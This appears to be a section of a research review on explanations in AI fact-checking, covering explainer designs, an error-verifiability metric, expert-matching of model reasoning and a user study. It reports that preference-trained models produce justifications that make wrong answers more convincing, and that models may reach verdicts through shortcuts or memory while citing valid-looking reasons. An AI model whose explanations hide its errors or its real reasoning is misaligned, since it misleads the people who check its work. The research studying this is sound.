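Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the verdict model is right on 80 of 100 claims. A separate explainer that doesn't know the verdict also argues for the correct side on 80. If their errors are independent, the two outputs conflict on 32 claims, 16 where the verdict is wrong and 16 where it is correct. The other four wrong verdicts come with an explanation that supports them. If the explainer knows the verdict and always defends it, all 20 wrong verdicts come with a supporting explanation. Real errors would overlap, because some claims are hard for both models, so fewer wrong verdicts would produce a conflict. Still, a system could send conflicting cases to a human fact-checker.

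The other objection is that the explanation has no link to the computation that produced the verdict. The explainer receives only the label, so its explanation can't reveal whether the verdict came from a shortcut, such as refuting every claim that contains "zero".

No study covered here compares explaining after the verdict with a joint model under equal conditions. When Brand and colleagues compared E-BART with two separate models, the separate explainer didn't receive the verdict. Zarharan and colleagues gave their models the true verdict in the explanation task. The CheckThat! papers include no joint model. A fair comparison would use the same base model, evidence and training claims for both designs, give the explainer the verdict model's own predictions, and score explanations of right and wrong verdicts separately.

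### Whether a justification exposes a wrong answer

An explanation with no link to the verdict model could still be useful if it helped readers notice mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this property error verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?* and measure it by how often a rater who sees an answer and its justification correctly judges whether the answer is right.

A plain average would reward raters who trust everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater without the justification judged it correctly. They then average the raters' accuracy over the groups:

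$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}})$$

FP stands for wrong answers that the rater accepted without the justification, and TN for wrong answers that the rater rejected. FN stands for right answers that the rater rejected, and TP for right answers that the rater accepted. A rater who accepts everything scores 0 on the wrong answers and 1 on the right ones, so v_bal is 0.5.

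In a study with 40 maths answers, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152. The justifications clearly didn't help much, but this difference doesn't show that they do harm.

Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for the larger experiments, after finding that they agreed moderately with the students (a κ of about 0.5). Across seven models and five sets of maths and knowledge questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower v_bal scores, mainly because raters missed more of these models' errors. Training on human preferences seemed to make this worse. Tulu 3.1 8B's FP score on school maths problems fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after this training. The researchers suspect that the training makes wrong answers sound more convincing.

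Rewriting justifications in a different style or adding calibrated statements of confidence didn't help, but outside information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or a check against external facts. By analogy, an explainer that only rewords the verdict model's evidence probably won't help readers catch that model's mistakes, but one that searches for new evidence might.

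The questions behind these results weren't fact-checks, and the justifications usually came before the answers, so the results aren't evidence against explaining afterwards in particular. A wrong answer can evidently also look convincing when the justification comes first.

### Right verdicts by a different route

A correct verdict with a sound explanation reveals little about how the model reached the verdict, because several arguments can support the same one. *Beyond Verdicts* measured how often models argue the way experts do. It used 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real study, and a reviewer from the site Health Feedback had explained what was wrong with each claim.

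The researchers split every explanation into lines of reasoning, each consisting of facts about the study, a premise and the fallacy in the claim. A model's line matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and its other parts had a similar meaning. The researchers checked whether the lines that didn't match were supported by the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

| Model | Claims with a line of reasoning that matches the expert's | Lines that match | Lines that match or are otherwise valid |
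| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.5% | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 11.9% | 86.9% |

The first column includes claims on which the model gave the wrong verdict. Among claims it correctly rejected, GPT-5 matched the expert at most about 43% of the time, and the other two models about 20%. Roughly four in five lines of reasoning were acceptable, but most of them differed from the expert's.

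The matching rates may be too low, since two explanations can make the same point under different fallacy names. The models agreed only moderately on which fallacy a claim committed (κ between 0.43 and 0.51). The validity rates may be too high, because one of the paper's authors, who knew which model had written each explanation, rechecked the lines that an automatic test had found unsupported. The recheck raised the share of Qwen3's lines counted as unmatched but supported by the study from 49.6% to 81.1%.

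All three models also rejected more of the claims without evidence than with the full study. GPT-5 rejected 84.9% without evidence and 74.6% with the study, while Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 76.6% and 44.6%. Some models may have remembered the published reviews or tended to reject health claims. A model could reject a claim for either reason and then write a valid explanation that cites the study.

### How explanations affect people using a fact-checking tool

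In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 406 crowd workers and journalists, who judged news articles using an AI system's truthfulness rating. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a free-text explanation.

People found the system significantly more useful and easier to understand when it gave either kind of explanation, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. In the group without explanations, 20.3% asked for more information about how the AI had reached its rating, compared with 10.0% of those who saw highlights and 8.3% of those who saw free text.

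The effect on accuracy was less clear. Both crowd workers and journalists had the highest median accuracy with free-text explanations, but individual results also varied more. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations don't consistently improve performance and can lead people to rely too much on the system. They report no significance test for accuracy and no separate results for articles that the AI rated wrongly, so their data can't show how often an explanation led someone to make a mistake.

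The researchers took the free-text explanations from human experts, including fact-checkers at Snopes, rather than from a model, to simulate an ideal explainer. A real model would sometimes have to explain a wrong rating, and people would probably do worse with its explanations than with the experts'.
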